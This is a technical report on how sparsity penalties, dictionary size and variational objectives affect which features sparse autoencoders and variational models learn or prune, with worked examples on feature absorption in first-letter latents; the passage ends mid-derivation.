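# How sparsity penalty and dictionary size change which learned features survive

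## How a sparsity penalty and a latent budget select features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to turn that activity into a list of features a person can read. Each entry is a latent, a learned unit with its own direction and an activation that is zero on most inputs. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) recount how Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and described some of the latents as responding to deception, sycophancy or vulnerabilities in code. Such a list would be useful to someone auditing a model for dangerous traits.

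Whoever trains an SAE has to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty, which discourages latents from firing, and the width, or latent budget, which is the number of latents available, used or not. Changing either setting can change which features appear, how broad they are and when their latents fire. Variational Bayes models, another family of networks that learn compressed descriptions of data, have a similar problem because their training objective can switch units off altogether. An auditor needs to know whether any one choice of settings gives a complete and reproducible list of features.

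### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes an activation, a vector of numbers, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many sparse autoencoder (SAE) experiments, this vector has 768 entries. The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

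SAE work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

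A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so a readout of one feature also picks up traces of others.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is present (value 1) independently with probability p. The positive part of h recovers the first feature and the positive part of −h recovers the second, unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both look absent. That happens with probability p², or one input in 10,000 for features present on 1% of inputs. The readout has to be nonlinear,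 because the best linear one misses half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors, and an SAE is meant to separate them.

Both hypotheses are working assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of interpretability research, treats the linear view as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cites much evidence of representations that single directions describe badly. It also points out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, and that methods like SAEs can return readable latents even when there is no superposition to undo. Readable latents are therefore weak evidence that the model stores its features in that form.

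### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation and let the SAE have n latents. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder computes the latent activations z and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of W measures how well the input matches one latent, and the offset c raises or lowers the threshold for firing. The encoder subtracts the constant vector b, and the decoder adds it back. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the n columns together are the dictionary. Usually n is much larger than the number of entries in x; Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

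Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

averaged over a large sample of text. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and its weight λ (lambda) sets the price of activity. With far more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild x from many small activations that mean nothing in particular, and the penalty is there to rule those out.

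L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32, among other sizes. At that size, one latent in 384 is active on each token, on average.

### Four ways to set sparsity

The penalty above is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the activations. Ideally, it would penalize the number of active latents, but a small change to a weight almost never changes that number, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The sum is a workable substitute, but it can fall without any latent becoming inactive. Halving every activation and doubling every column of D halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain that this is why people training SAEs usually fix the decoder columns at length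 one.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty. On each input, the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The drawback is that a token carrying almost no information uses as many latents as a complicated one.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit of k latents per input. It keeps the m × k largest activations across a batch of m inputs, so each input uses k latents only on average. In one trained model that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in several batches. Otherwise, the latents active on one input would depend on which other inputs were in the batch.

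JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is λ times the actual number of active latents. Because the loss has no usable gradient with respect to the thresholds, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use values close to a threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

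With TopK and BatchTopK, the trainer picks L0, while with L1 and JumpReLU, the trainer picks λ and finds out the L0 afterwards. The λ needed to reach a given L0 varies from model to model, so the same λ in two experiments may not produce the same sparsity. For their sparsest JumpReLU SAEs, with a target of 16 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used a λ of 0.004 on GPT-2 small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Under all four rules, the trainer chooses the width separately.

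### What the penalty does to a single latent

Take one latent with a fixed direction, and suppose that its ideal contribution on some input is a. Under the L1 penalty the activation z should minimise

(a − z)² + λz, with z at least 0.

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. Where that value is negative, the best permitted choice is zero. Hence

z = max(0, a − λ/2).

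With λ = 0.4, every contribution loses 0.2, and any contribution smaller than that becomes zero. A contribution of 1.0 shrinks to 0.8 because the full value would incur a penalty of 0.40, whereas 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.32 and an error of 0.04, for a total of 0.36. A contribution of 0.15 becomes zero because keeping it would incur a penalty of 0.06, while dropping it adds an error of only 0.0225.

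Statisticians know this effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that SAEs systematically underestimate activation strengths as a result. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the same reduction and checks it on Pythia-70M, a small open model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original activations.

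An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the loss for each activation above zero, whatever its size. Dropping a contribution of size a adds a² to the loss, so keeping it at full size gives a lower loss only when a² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1.0 survives at full size, and everything below about 0.63 is dropped. TopK keeps the k largest contributions on each input, so a contribution of 0.15 survives if fewer than k others are larger. Of the four rules, only L1 shrinks the contributions it keeps, but all four discard weak ones.

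### Why weak features dropping out is only part of it

An auditor cannot train one SAE at a low penalty and assume that the features learned at higher penalties will be a subset of its features. The one-latent example suggests otherwise, because it implies that raising the penalty removes features from weakest to strongest and lowering it restores them in reverse order.

Even for shrinkage, the formula is slightly inaccurate. It has no term for how often a feature occurs, but in the Pythia-70M experiment the latents that needed the largest correction were frequent ones as well as weak ones.

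The example's larger limitation is that it held the direction fixed. In real training, the columns of D also move under the same loss, so the candidates change along with the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so representing a coloured shape takes two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so it takes only one.

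The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents a combination of features than when each feature has its own latent. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1, the L1 penalty for two separate latents is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them has an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. A penalty that counts active latents would count two in the first case and one in the second. The reconstruction can be equally good either way, so a trainer who widens the dictionary from six latents to nine may lose "blue" and "square" from the learned features, even though neither was weak.

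Some evidence from trained models suggests that directions matter more than shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues built the Gated SAE to remove shrinkage by estimating whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. It reconstructed activations better, but Shi and colleagues report that removing shrinkage explained only a small part of the gain and that most of it was associated with better learned directions. In simulated data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low or too high changes the learned directions.

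### What an auditor wants from an inventory

In this report, the inventory is the list of working latents with their interpretations. Leask and colleagues describe an ideal inventory as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no entry breaks down into simpler ones.

The inventory should have a latent for every feature that the model represents. Completeness is hard to check because nobody has the true list of features for a language model, and the Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3 Sonnet expected their own list to be orders of magnitude short. Each latent should also have only one meaning, because otherwise its description will be wrong for some of what it responds to.

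The latent should also fire whenever its feature is present. A reader of the list is most likely to overlook this requirement, because people usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Those inputs can all fit the description even if the latent stays silent on others that contain the feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of a latent that appears to track cities in the United States but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit. An auditor who used it as a detector would miss both cities, and the strongest examples would give no sign of the problem.

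Stability comes in three kinds. Stability across penalties means that the latents which survive a change in λ or k keep their directions and meanings. Stability across widths means that a larger dictionary adds latents and leaves the old ones recognisable. Seed stability is the extent to which the same latents reappear when training is repeated with only the random seed changed. Researchers usually test all three by measuring the angle between decoder columns and counting two latents as the same if the angle is small enough.

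Changing the penalty or width alters the problem that training solves, so some change in the learned features is reasonable, whereas any difference caused by changing only the seed is arbitrary. Seed variation also confounds comparisons across penalties or widths. Two SAEs of different widths, for example, normally have different random initializations as well. Barez and colleagues make this point about comparisons between SAE designs, few of which rigorously account for seed variation.

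Restarting training can change which features a dictionary learns, and this may be because several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. In classical theory, training can recover the true directions, up to their order and scale, when those directions are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that heavy overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models, and they advise treating SAE latents as one valid approximate description among several. Even a latent that appears in every run, such as one for "blue square", could still be the wrong unit.

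### The failures by name

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, a broad latent fails to fire where a narrower latent has taken over its contribution. For example, a latent for "New York" fires but the one for American cities does not. In feature hedging, one latent mixes correlated features when there are too few latents or active slots.

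Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty and find that it gets worse as the SAE gets wider. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, because a latent that blends two correlated features lowers the error more than one that tracks only one of them. Hedging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, so shrinking the dictionary to reduce absorption should increase it.

A dead latent is one that does not fire on any input in a stated evaluation sample. A latent for something very rare can look dead in a short test, so Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead only after 10 million tokens without activity. In variational Bayes models, over-pruning occurs when training switches off useful units that the data could have supported, because the objective also penalizes the information that each unit carries. A dead latent is not necessarily over-pruned, since there may have been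 nothing left for it to represent.

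## Variational Bayes models that switch off units they could use

A variational autoencoder (VAE), like an SAE, passes its input through a layer of latents and rebuilds the input from them. But for each input, a VAE's encoder gives every latent a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw from each distribution. Training also pulls each distribution towards a prior, usually the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A latent whose distribution equals the prior on every input gives the decoder only noise. VAEs often finish training with many latents in that state, and researchers disagree about whether this is useful pruning or a fault.

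### Fit minus divergence from the prior

Write q for the distribution that the encoder gives the latents, and z for the values drawn from it. Training maximises

average of log p(x | z) − β × KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the fit, the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior, in nats (units of information, each about 1.44 bits). In the standard objective, the weight β is 1, which makes the objective a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the whole model. The negative of this bound is the variational free energy.

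For one latent on one input, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and it is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If the decoder ignores a latent, changing μ and σ² has no effect on the fit, so the objective is highest when the latent equals its prior on every input. To carry information, the latent needs a mean that moves with the input and a variance below 1. With σ² = 0.1 and squared means that average 0.9, the divergence averages ½(0.9 + 0.1 − 1 + 2.3), or about 1.15 nats per input. At β = 1 this latent has to improve the fit by more than 1.15 nats per input, or the model would do better with the latent at its prior.

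### The survival threshold in a linear model

In a linear model one can work out exactly which latents survive. Suppose that the decoder is linear and the noise variance is fixed at s². The problem then splits into separate problems, one for each principal component of the data (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation). Take a component x with mean zero and variance v. The decoder rebuilds it as wz, and the encoder gives z the mean mx and the variance τ². Averaged over the data and without constants, the loss is

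[v(1 − wm)² + w²τ²] / 2s² + (β/2)(m²v + τ² − 1 − ln τ²)

For a given w, the best encoder has m = w/(w² + βs²) and τ² = βs²/(w² + βs²). Putting these back in, and writing D for w² + βs², leaves

(β/2)[v/D + ln(D/βs²)]

This expression falls as D rises towards v and increases beyond it. But D cannot be smaller than βs², its value when w is zero. If v is greater than βs², the best choice is therefore w² = v − βs². If not, the best choice is w = 0, and the latent returns to its prior. **A component survives only if its variance in the data exceeds βs².**

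Suppose the data have four components, with variances 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3, and s² = 0.5.

| β | Threshold βs² | Variances of the survivors | Share of each survivor's amplitude rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5, 2, 0.8 | 90%, 75%, 37.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5, 2 | 80%, 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |

The last column is 1 − βs²/v, so the surviving units shrink too, and those with the smallest v shrink most. Survival depends on β and s² only through their product, so doubling the divergence weight β has the same effect as doubling the assumed noise variance s².

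The threshold does not depend on the number of latents. A model with 400 latents keeps the same three components at β = 1 and leaves the other 397 latents at the prior. In SAEs, by contrast, the number of live latents usually grows with dictionary size.

Losing the component with variance 0.3 is reasonable. The assumed noise alone would produce a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so the data contain no sign of a signal there. In this linear model at β = 1, the variational bound is exact at the optimum, and the model keeps the same components that maximum likelihood would. The component with variance 0.8 has 0.3 more variance than noise would explain. The model uses it at β = 1 but drops it at β = 2, so this over-pruning comes from the trainer's choice of β.

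### Pruning that starts from the right answer

In nonlinear models, over-pruning can happen even at β = 1. David MacKay drew attention to the problem in a 2001 note, *Local Minima, Symmetry-Breaking, and Model Pruning in Variational Free Energy Minimization*, where he asked why variational methods sometimes remove parts of a model and whether they should.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Bayesian neural networks, which apply the variational objective to weights instead of latents. Each weight has a prior and a learned distribution, and the common mean-field version treats the weights as independent. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained such a network with 50 hidden units on Boston Housing, a regression dataset with 506 examples and 13 inputs. After training, 39 of the units had no effect on the output. For each of these units,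 the learned distribution of the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the distributions of the incoming weights had returned to their priors.

Switching off a unit can lower the KL penalty, which measures how far the weights' distributions are from their priors, because the unit has many incoming weights and only one outgoing weight. The outgoing weight can't return to its prior, because a random outgoing weight would add noise to every prediction, so it has to stay near zero with little uncertainty. If its standard deviation falls to 0.01 under a standard normal prior, its penalty is about 4.1 nats. The 13 incoming weights then no longer affect the predictions and can return to their priors, where their penalty is zero. If each had a penalty of half a nat before, this removes 6.5 nats, while the outgoing weight adds at most 4.1. Switching the unit off therefore improves the objective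 unless the fit worsens by more than the difference.

As the units disappeared, the network's predictions on its training data improved at first and then got slightly worse. They should not get worse if the network is discarding only spare capacity.

Trippe and Turner then checked whether a bad starting point was to blame. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network at random from the prior, generated data from that network, and trained a second network of the same size, starting from the true weights with very little uncertainty. Many units still switched off as the uncertainty grew, and the learned functions turned into a few steps, one for each remaining unit. So neither a bad starting point nor a model of the wrong form explains why the units switched off. With few data points, most of the outgoing weights should remain uncertain, but training set them to zero with high confidence.

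In runs of the simulation with 5, 25 and 100 data points, more data led to less pruning. This is consistent with the objective, because each data point adds to the fit term while the divergence of the weights is counted only once. With more data, a useful unit's improvement to the fit is therefore more likely to outweigh the divergence it adds.

It is less clear whether pruning damages predictions on new data. Trippe and Turner compared the mean-field network with one whose weight variances were fixed, which prevents it from pruning in this way. On a dataset about yachts, the fixed-variance network had an average held-out log-likelihood of −0.70, against −1.00 for the mean-field network. On Boston Housing the scores were −2.54 and −2.62, a gap of about one standard error, and on a dataset about concrete the mean-field network did better. A third, more flexible approximation did worse than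 mean-field on most of the datasets, but its training lacked a technique the other two used to reduce gradient noise.

### Why the bound rewards simpler models

At β = 1, the variational objective equals the log-probability of the data minus the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, the distribution that exact Bayesian inference would give. Training can therefore raise the objective by making the data more probable or by changing the model so that q fits the true posterior more closely. Trippe and Turner attribute over-pruning to the second effect. Once a unit is off, the true posterior of its incoming weights is the prior, and q can match it exactly.

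*Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, by Turner, Berkes and Sahani, uses a model with two latents that shows how large this effect can be. Each latent has a direction in a two-dimensional space, the observation is the sum of their contributions plus noise, and q treats the latents as independent. Independence is wrong when the directions overlap, because evidence for one latent is then evidence against the other. With directions of length one and a noise variance of 0.5, the gap between the objective and the true log-probability is about 0.29 nats per observation when the directions are parallel, 0.13 at an angle of 45 degrees and zero when they are perpendicular. Setting one of the directions to zero also closes the gap. Spare latents in the linear model therefore do not share a component, because two parallel latents explain the data no better than one and leave a gap.

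The same effect could distort the results when a variational objective is used to find features in superposition, whose directions are assumed to overlap. A model can close the gap by dropping one of two overlapping features or by rotating their directions apart, and neither change reflects the data. The effect should be weaker for rare features than in this example, where both latents contribute to every observation.

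### Active units in image and graph models

To count the latents that a VAE uses, researchers measure how much each latent's mean μ varies across inputs. Yeung, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders*, call a unit active if the variance of its mean is above 0.02. Khan, Anwaar and Kleinsteuber (2020), in *Epitomic Variational Graph Autoencoder*, use a cutoff of 0.01. In the linear model above, the variance of the mean is 1 − βs²/v. At β = 1, this is about 0.016 for a component with variance v = 0.508, so the latent is active under the 0.01 cutoff but not the 0.02 cutoff. Most latents are far from either cutoff, but counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

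Yeung and colleagues trained a VAE with 50 latents on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the standard KL weight, β = 1, about 30 latents were active and the rest had collapsed to the prior. Lowering the weight activated more latents and sharpened the reconstructions, but it did not improve the digits the model generated from latents drawn from the prior. Their explanation is that the model uses the extra latents to fit the regions around its training examples, and draws from the prior mostly fall elsewhere.

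Khan and colleagues found a more extreme case in a VAE for graphs, trained on a network of citations between papers. With the standard weight on the divergence, only one of its 16 latents was active, and the other 15 had a divergence of about 0.03 nats each. Kipf and Welling's original version avoided this because its code divides the divergence by the number of nodes in the graph. On the same citation network, this gives a weight of about 0.0003, and all 16 latents are active. Khan and colleagues point out that the original paper does not mention this division. Anyone reimplementing the model from the paper would therefore get only one active latent.

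VAE latents can collapse because of how optimisation proceeds, a cause that the simulated Bayesian networks exclude. Yeung and colleagues noticed that latents collapse early in training, when the decoder is still poor and reducing the divergence is the easiest way to lower the loss. A collapsed latent almost never becomes active again, even if a better decoder could have used it later. SAE latents can also die because of how optimisation proceeds.

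### Pruning as model selection, and the case against it

Many statisticians want a method that removes parts of a model. Comparing models by the probability they assign to the data accounts for both accuracy and complexity, so a part that adds complexity without improving accuracy should be removed. *Principled Pruning of Bayesian Neural Networks through Variational Free Energy Minimization* (Beckers, 2022) deliberately uses the free energy to decide what to remove, and reports better performance than leading pruning methods. Trippe and Turner themselves cite a network by Blundell and colleagues that lost 98% of its weights while its error on MNIST rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

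The objective does compress the models, but this does not show that the resulting size is right. Yeung and colleagues observed over-pruning even in VAEs that underfit their data, which had no spare capacity to discard. Trippe and Turner have stronger evidence from simulations in which they knew the data came from 50 units. They think the high compressibility of these networks may be a symptom of over-pruning.

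Both sides can be right about different models. A network with far more units than its task needs can lose most of them safely, and an accuracy score will show that the loss was harmless. But a feature that matters to a safety auditor may be rare and contribute little to average accuracy, in which case its removal would look just like successful model selection.

### Remedies for over-pruning

Lowering β keeps more latents active but worsens generation, as both VAE studies describe. An auditor who only wants to read the latents may not mind that, but a lower β also makes the model more like an ordinary autoencoder, with less pressure to leave out anything that helps reconstruction. Some researchers raise β gradually during training, which gives the decoder time to learn to use each latent, and others require groups of latents to keep a minimum divergence. Yeung and colleagues object that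 such schedules need tuning by hand and give up the principled penalty that made the VAE attractive.

They also tried dropout, which randomly disables latents during training. It raised the number of active latents, but the extra ones repeated information that others already carried, and both reconstructions and generated digits were blurry. Counting active latents alone would therefore have made dropout look successful.

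Their own proposal, the epitomic VAE, divides the latents into small groups. Each input uses a single group, and the divergence penalty counts only the latents in that group. A latent can then be useful for a few inputs without adding to the penalty for all the others. In their MNIST tests with groups of two, going from 2 to 20 latents increased the variety of the generated digits without making them worse, while an ordinary VAE produced worse digits as it grew. Khan and colleagues adapted the method to graphs and also got more active latents. The method replaces one setting with others, since the trainer has to choose the size of the groups and how much they overlap.

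### Extra components that empty or duplicate

The number of working units can depend on a setting even when inference is exact. Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen showed this in 2011 for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups, each with its own weight and parameters. They studied the exact posterior when a model has more groups than the data do.

The answer depends on the prior for the weights, a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α that controls how evenly the groups are expected to share the data. Let d be the number of parameters that describe one group. Under some regularity conditions, as the amount of data grows:

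- if α is below d/2, the weights of the extra groups shrink to zero
- if α is above d/2, extra groups keep a substantial weight and copy real ones

For bell curves with unknown mean and variance, d is 2 and the dividing line is α = 1. Setting α to 0.5 empties the surplus groups, while setting it to 2 puts two or more groups in the same place. Both models fit the data equally well in the limit, so the number of non-empty groups is a poor guide to the number of real ones unless the reader also knows the prior.

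### Switching off for one input or for all of them

An SAE with an L1 penalty also turns latents off, but separately for each input. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to what the decoder receives from an unused latent. In an SAE it receives an exact zero, which doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the decoder can keep the latent's direction for inputs that need it. In a VAE it receives random noise, which would make the reconstruction worse unless the decoder gave that latent a weight of zero. Because the decoder uses the same weight for every input, this turns the latent off for all of them.

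The test data were 500,000 points from three flat four-dimensional subspaces inside a 40-dimensional space. An ideal model would have 12 latents in total and use four of them on any one point. The VAE used 13 latents on each subspace. Its total was roughly right, so it had not over-pruned, but its latents did not indicate which subspace a point came from. An SAE with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8 latents across the three subspaces. Even a TopK SAE with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because it did not use the same four latents for every point in a subspace.

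Lu and colleagues propose a hybrid, VAEase, which multiplies each sampled value by 1 − σ before decoding. An unused latent has σ close to 1, so the decoder receives a value close to zero, as in an SAE. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents on the three subspaces. On activations from a Pythia language model, it averaged 22.5 active latents per input with a reconstruction error of 39.5. A TopK SAE used 30 latents with an error of 45.1, and the VAE used 87.9 with an error of 48.0. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the active latents represented, so the language-model result shows that VAEase's code is more compact, but not whether it is easier to interpret.

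### SAEs with a variational objective

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) combined the two methods more directly by adding the VAE's divergence to the loss of a TopK SAE. They used a one-layer language model and dictionaries of 2,048 latents, of which 256 fire on each token. The released code for this design fixes σ² at 1 and does no sampling, so the divergence reduces to ½μ² for each latent, an ordinary penalty on squared activations. Baker and Li confirmed that the variational SAE behaves like a TopK SAE with this penalty once details such as the initial size of the decoder weights also match. When those details differed, they alone produced clear differences in reconstruction and in how often latents fired.

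The squared penalty keeps latents in use instead of switching them off. In the plain TopK SAE, 75.4% of latents fired on less than 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the rate expected if all latents fired equally often, although nearly all fired at least once in a million tokens. With the penalty, almost none fired that rarely, but the share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 0.900 to about 0.846.

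Having more latents in regular use may not mean that a model has learned more distinct features, because some latents may be copies. The squared penalty on a contribution of size c is c² if one latent carries it, but only c²/2 if two latents with the same direction carry half each. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases. The squared penalty therefore favors copies, much as a large α does in a mixture model. Baker and Li infer this from the formula, and confirming it would require a count of near-duplicate directions.

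They also tested the design with learned variances and real sampling, and it failed. The noise enters before the TopK step, so it can change which latents the encoder keeps. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the typical gap between the last activation kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, while the smallest noise level the design allows is about 0.05. The researchers ran the same token through one trained model twice and divided the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once. The result was 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random selection, so an auditor would get a different list of active latents on each run.

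Sampling caused most of the damage. With β at 0.0001, the explained variance was 0.329, and removing the divergence raised it only to 0.351. Replacing TopK with JumpReLU made the selection steadier, but the trainer could no longer control sparsity. At the highest noise level, L0 was 122 against a target of 256. All these results come from one small model at one layer and one width.

A variational objective can work much better when its latents are on-off variables. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, which gives each latent a probability of being on and compares it with a prior firing rate learned from the data. BeFOND adjusts these probabilities over several steps for each input, without an encoder, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another during these steps. In simulated data with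 4,096 latents, it had no dead latents at any tested level of overlap, and it recovered the true directions better than the SAEs tested. When the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B activations was widened from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, the accuracy with which a single latent could identify a named concept rose from 0.771 to 0.789, about three times the gain of the standard SAEs. That score depends on the best latent for each concept, so it can rise whether or not the other latents stay the same.

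A prior on firing rates also changes how much a latent must improve the fit to survive. Suppose a latent is on for a fraction p of inputs, the prior has the same rate, and the model is always certain whether the latent is on. The divergence then averages −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats per input. This comes to about 3.3 nats per firing for a feature present on 10% of inputs, and about 7.9 for one present on 0.1%. The rare feature adds far less divergence in total, but at β = 1 it must improve the fit more than twice as much each time it fires for its latent to survive.

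## First-letter features that go silent when a narrower latent takes over

An SAE turns latents off separately for each input, so a latent can be inactive on an input where its feature is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named feature absorption and documented it in hundreds of SAEs. The paper studies a simple property, the first letter of a word, because the right answer is known for every token and Gemma 2 2B is good at naming first letters.

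### A latent for words that begin with S

The researchers gave the model prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter isn't given. They recorded the activation at that last word and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples one direction in activation space that marks a property. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent whose encoder row was closest to each probe's direction. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest.

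They scored each of these latents as a detector of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that begin with the letter, and recall is the share of the tokens beginning with the letter that it fires on. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a latent with perfect precision and an F1 of 0.81 has a recall of 0.68, so it misses about a third of the tokens that begin with its letter.

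In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 had an F1 of 0.81 for the letter S. In a sample prompt, it fired on every word beginning with S except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, fired instead. The model can spell "short", and the probe detects the S in its activation.

Latent 1085 also represents the letter S. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

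Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by setting one latent's activation to zero at a time and measuring the model's preference for S. They defined this preference as the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) for S minus the average logit for the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that only the ablated latent changed. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the preference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the component along the S probe from latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the model was getting the letter from the small S component inside the "short" latent.

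### How the absorption rate is defined

A letter can have several latents without any gap in coverage. In one SAE at layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is ordinary feature splitting, and an auditor who finds both latents has covered the letter. A measure of absorption has to set such cases aside, which Chanin and colleagues do as follows:

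1. Choose the latents that represent the letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score of a probe trained on the chosen latents by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the chosen latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, use a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate every latent's ablation effect. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
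4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens beginning with the letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers measured the absorption rate in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The rate rose as L0 fell, and it was higher in the wider SAEs. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35, meaning that another latent had replaced the first-letter latent on roughly a third of the tokens the probe could classify. Rates varied widely from letter to letter and showed no obvious trend across layers. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that the researchers trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using an L1 penalty for both models and also TopK for Llama.

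The rate depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand after looking at examples. They report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results. For instance, the threshold for the lead over the runner-up could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has estimated how often the procedure counts a token as absorbed when it is not. The rate may also be too low, because it leaves out tokens on which two or more latents share the letter information and tokens on which the letter's own latent still fires weakly.

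The measure also stops working in late layers. At around layer 18, Gemma 2 2B copies the letter information from the word itself to the position where it will write the answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only up to layer 17. They suggest replacing the ablation test with the share of the probe direction that each latent contributes, which would work in every layer but would no longer show that the model uses the contribution. All of these rates also come from a single task, so they give little idea of how common absorption is for other kinds of features.

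### Why a silent parent latent lowers the penalty

The explanation starts with a hierarchy of two features, a parent ("starts with S") and a child ("short") that is present only when the parent is. Suppose their directions f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has strength 1 when present. Both are present with probability p₁₁, and the parent is present alone with probability p₁₀.

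Now take an SAE with two latents and no offsets, and let δ (delta), a number from 0 to 1, be the share of the parent's direction that moves into the child's latent:

- parent latent: encoder row f₁ − δf₂, decoder column f₁
- child latent: encoder row f₂, decoder column f₂ + δf₁

If only the parent is present, the parent latent's activation is 1 and the child latent's is 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. If both are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The reconstruction is then

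(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. The reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to prefer one value of δ to another, and the sparsity penalty decides. The expected sum of the activations is

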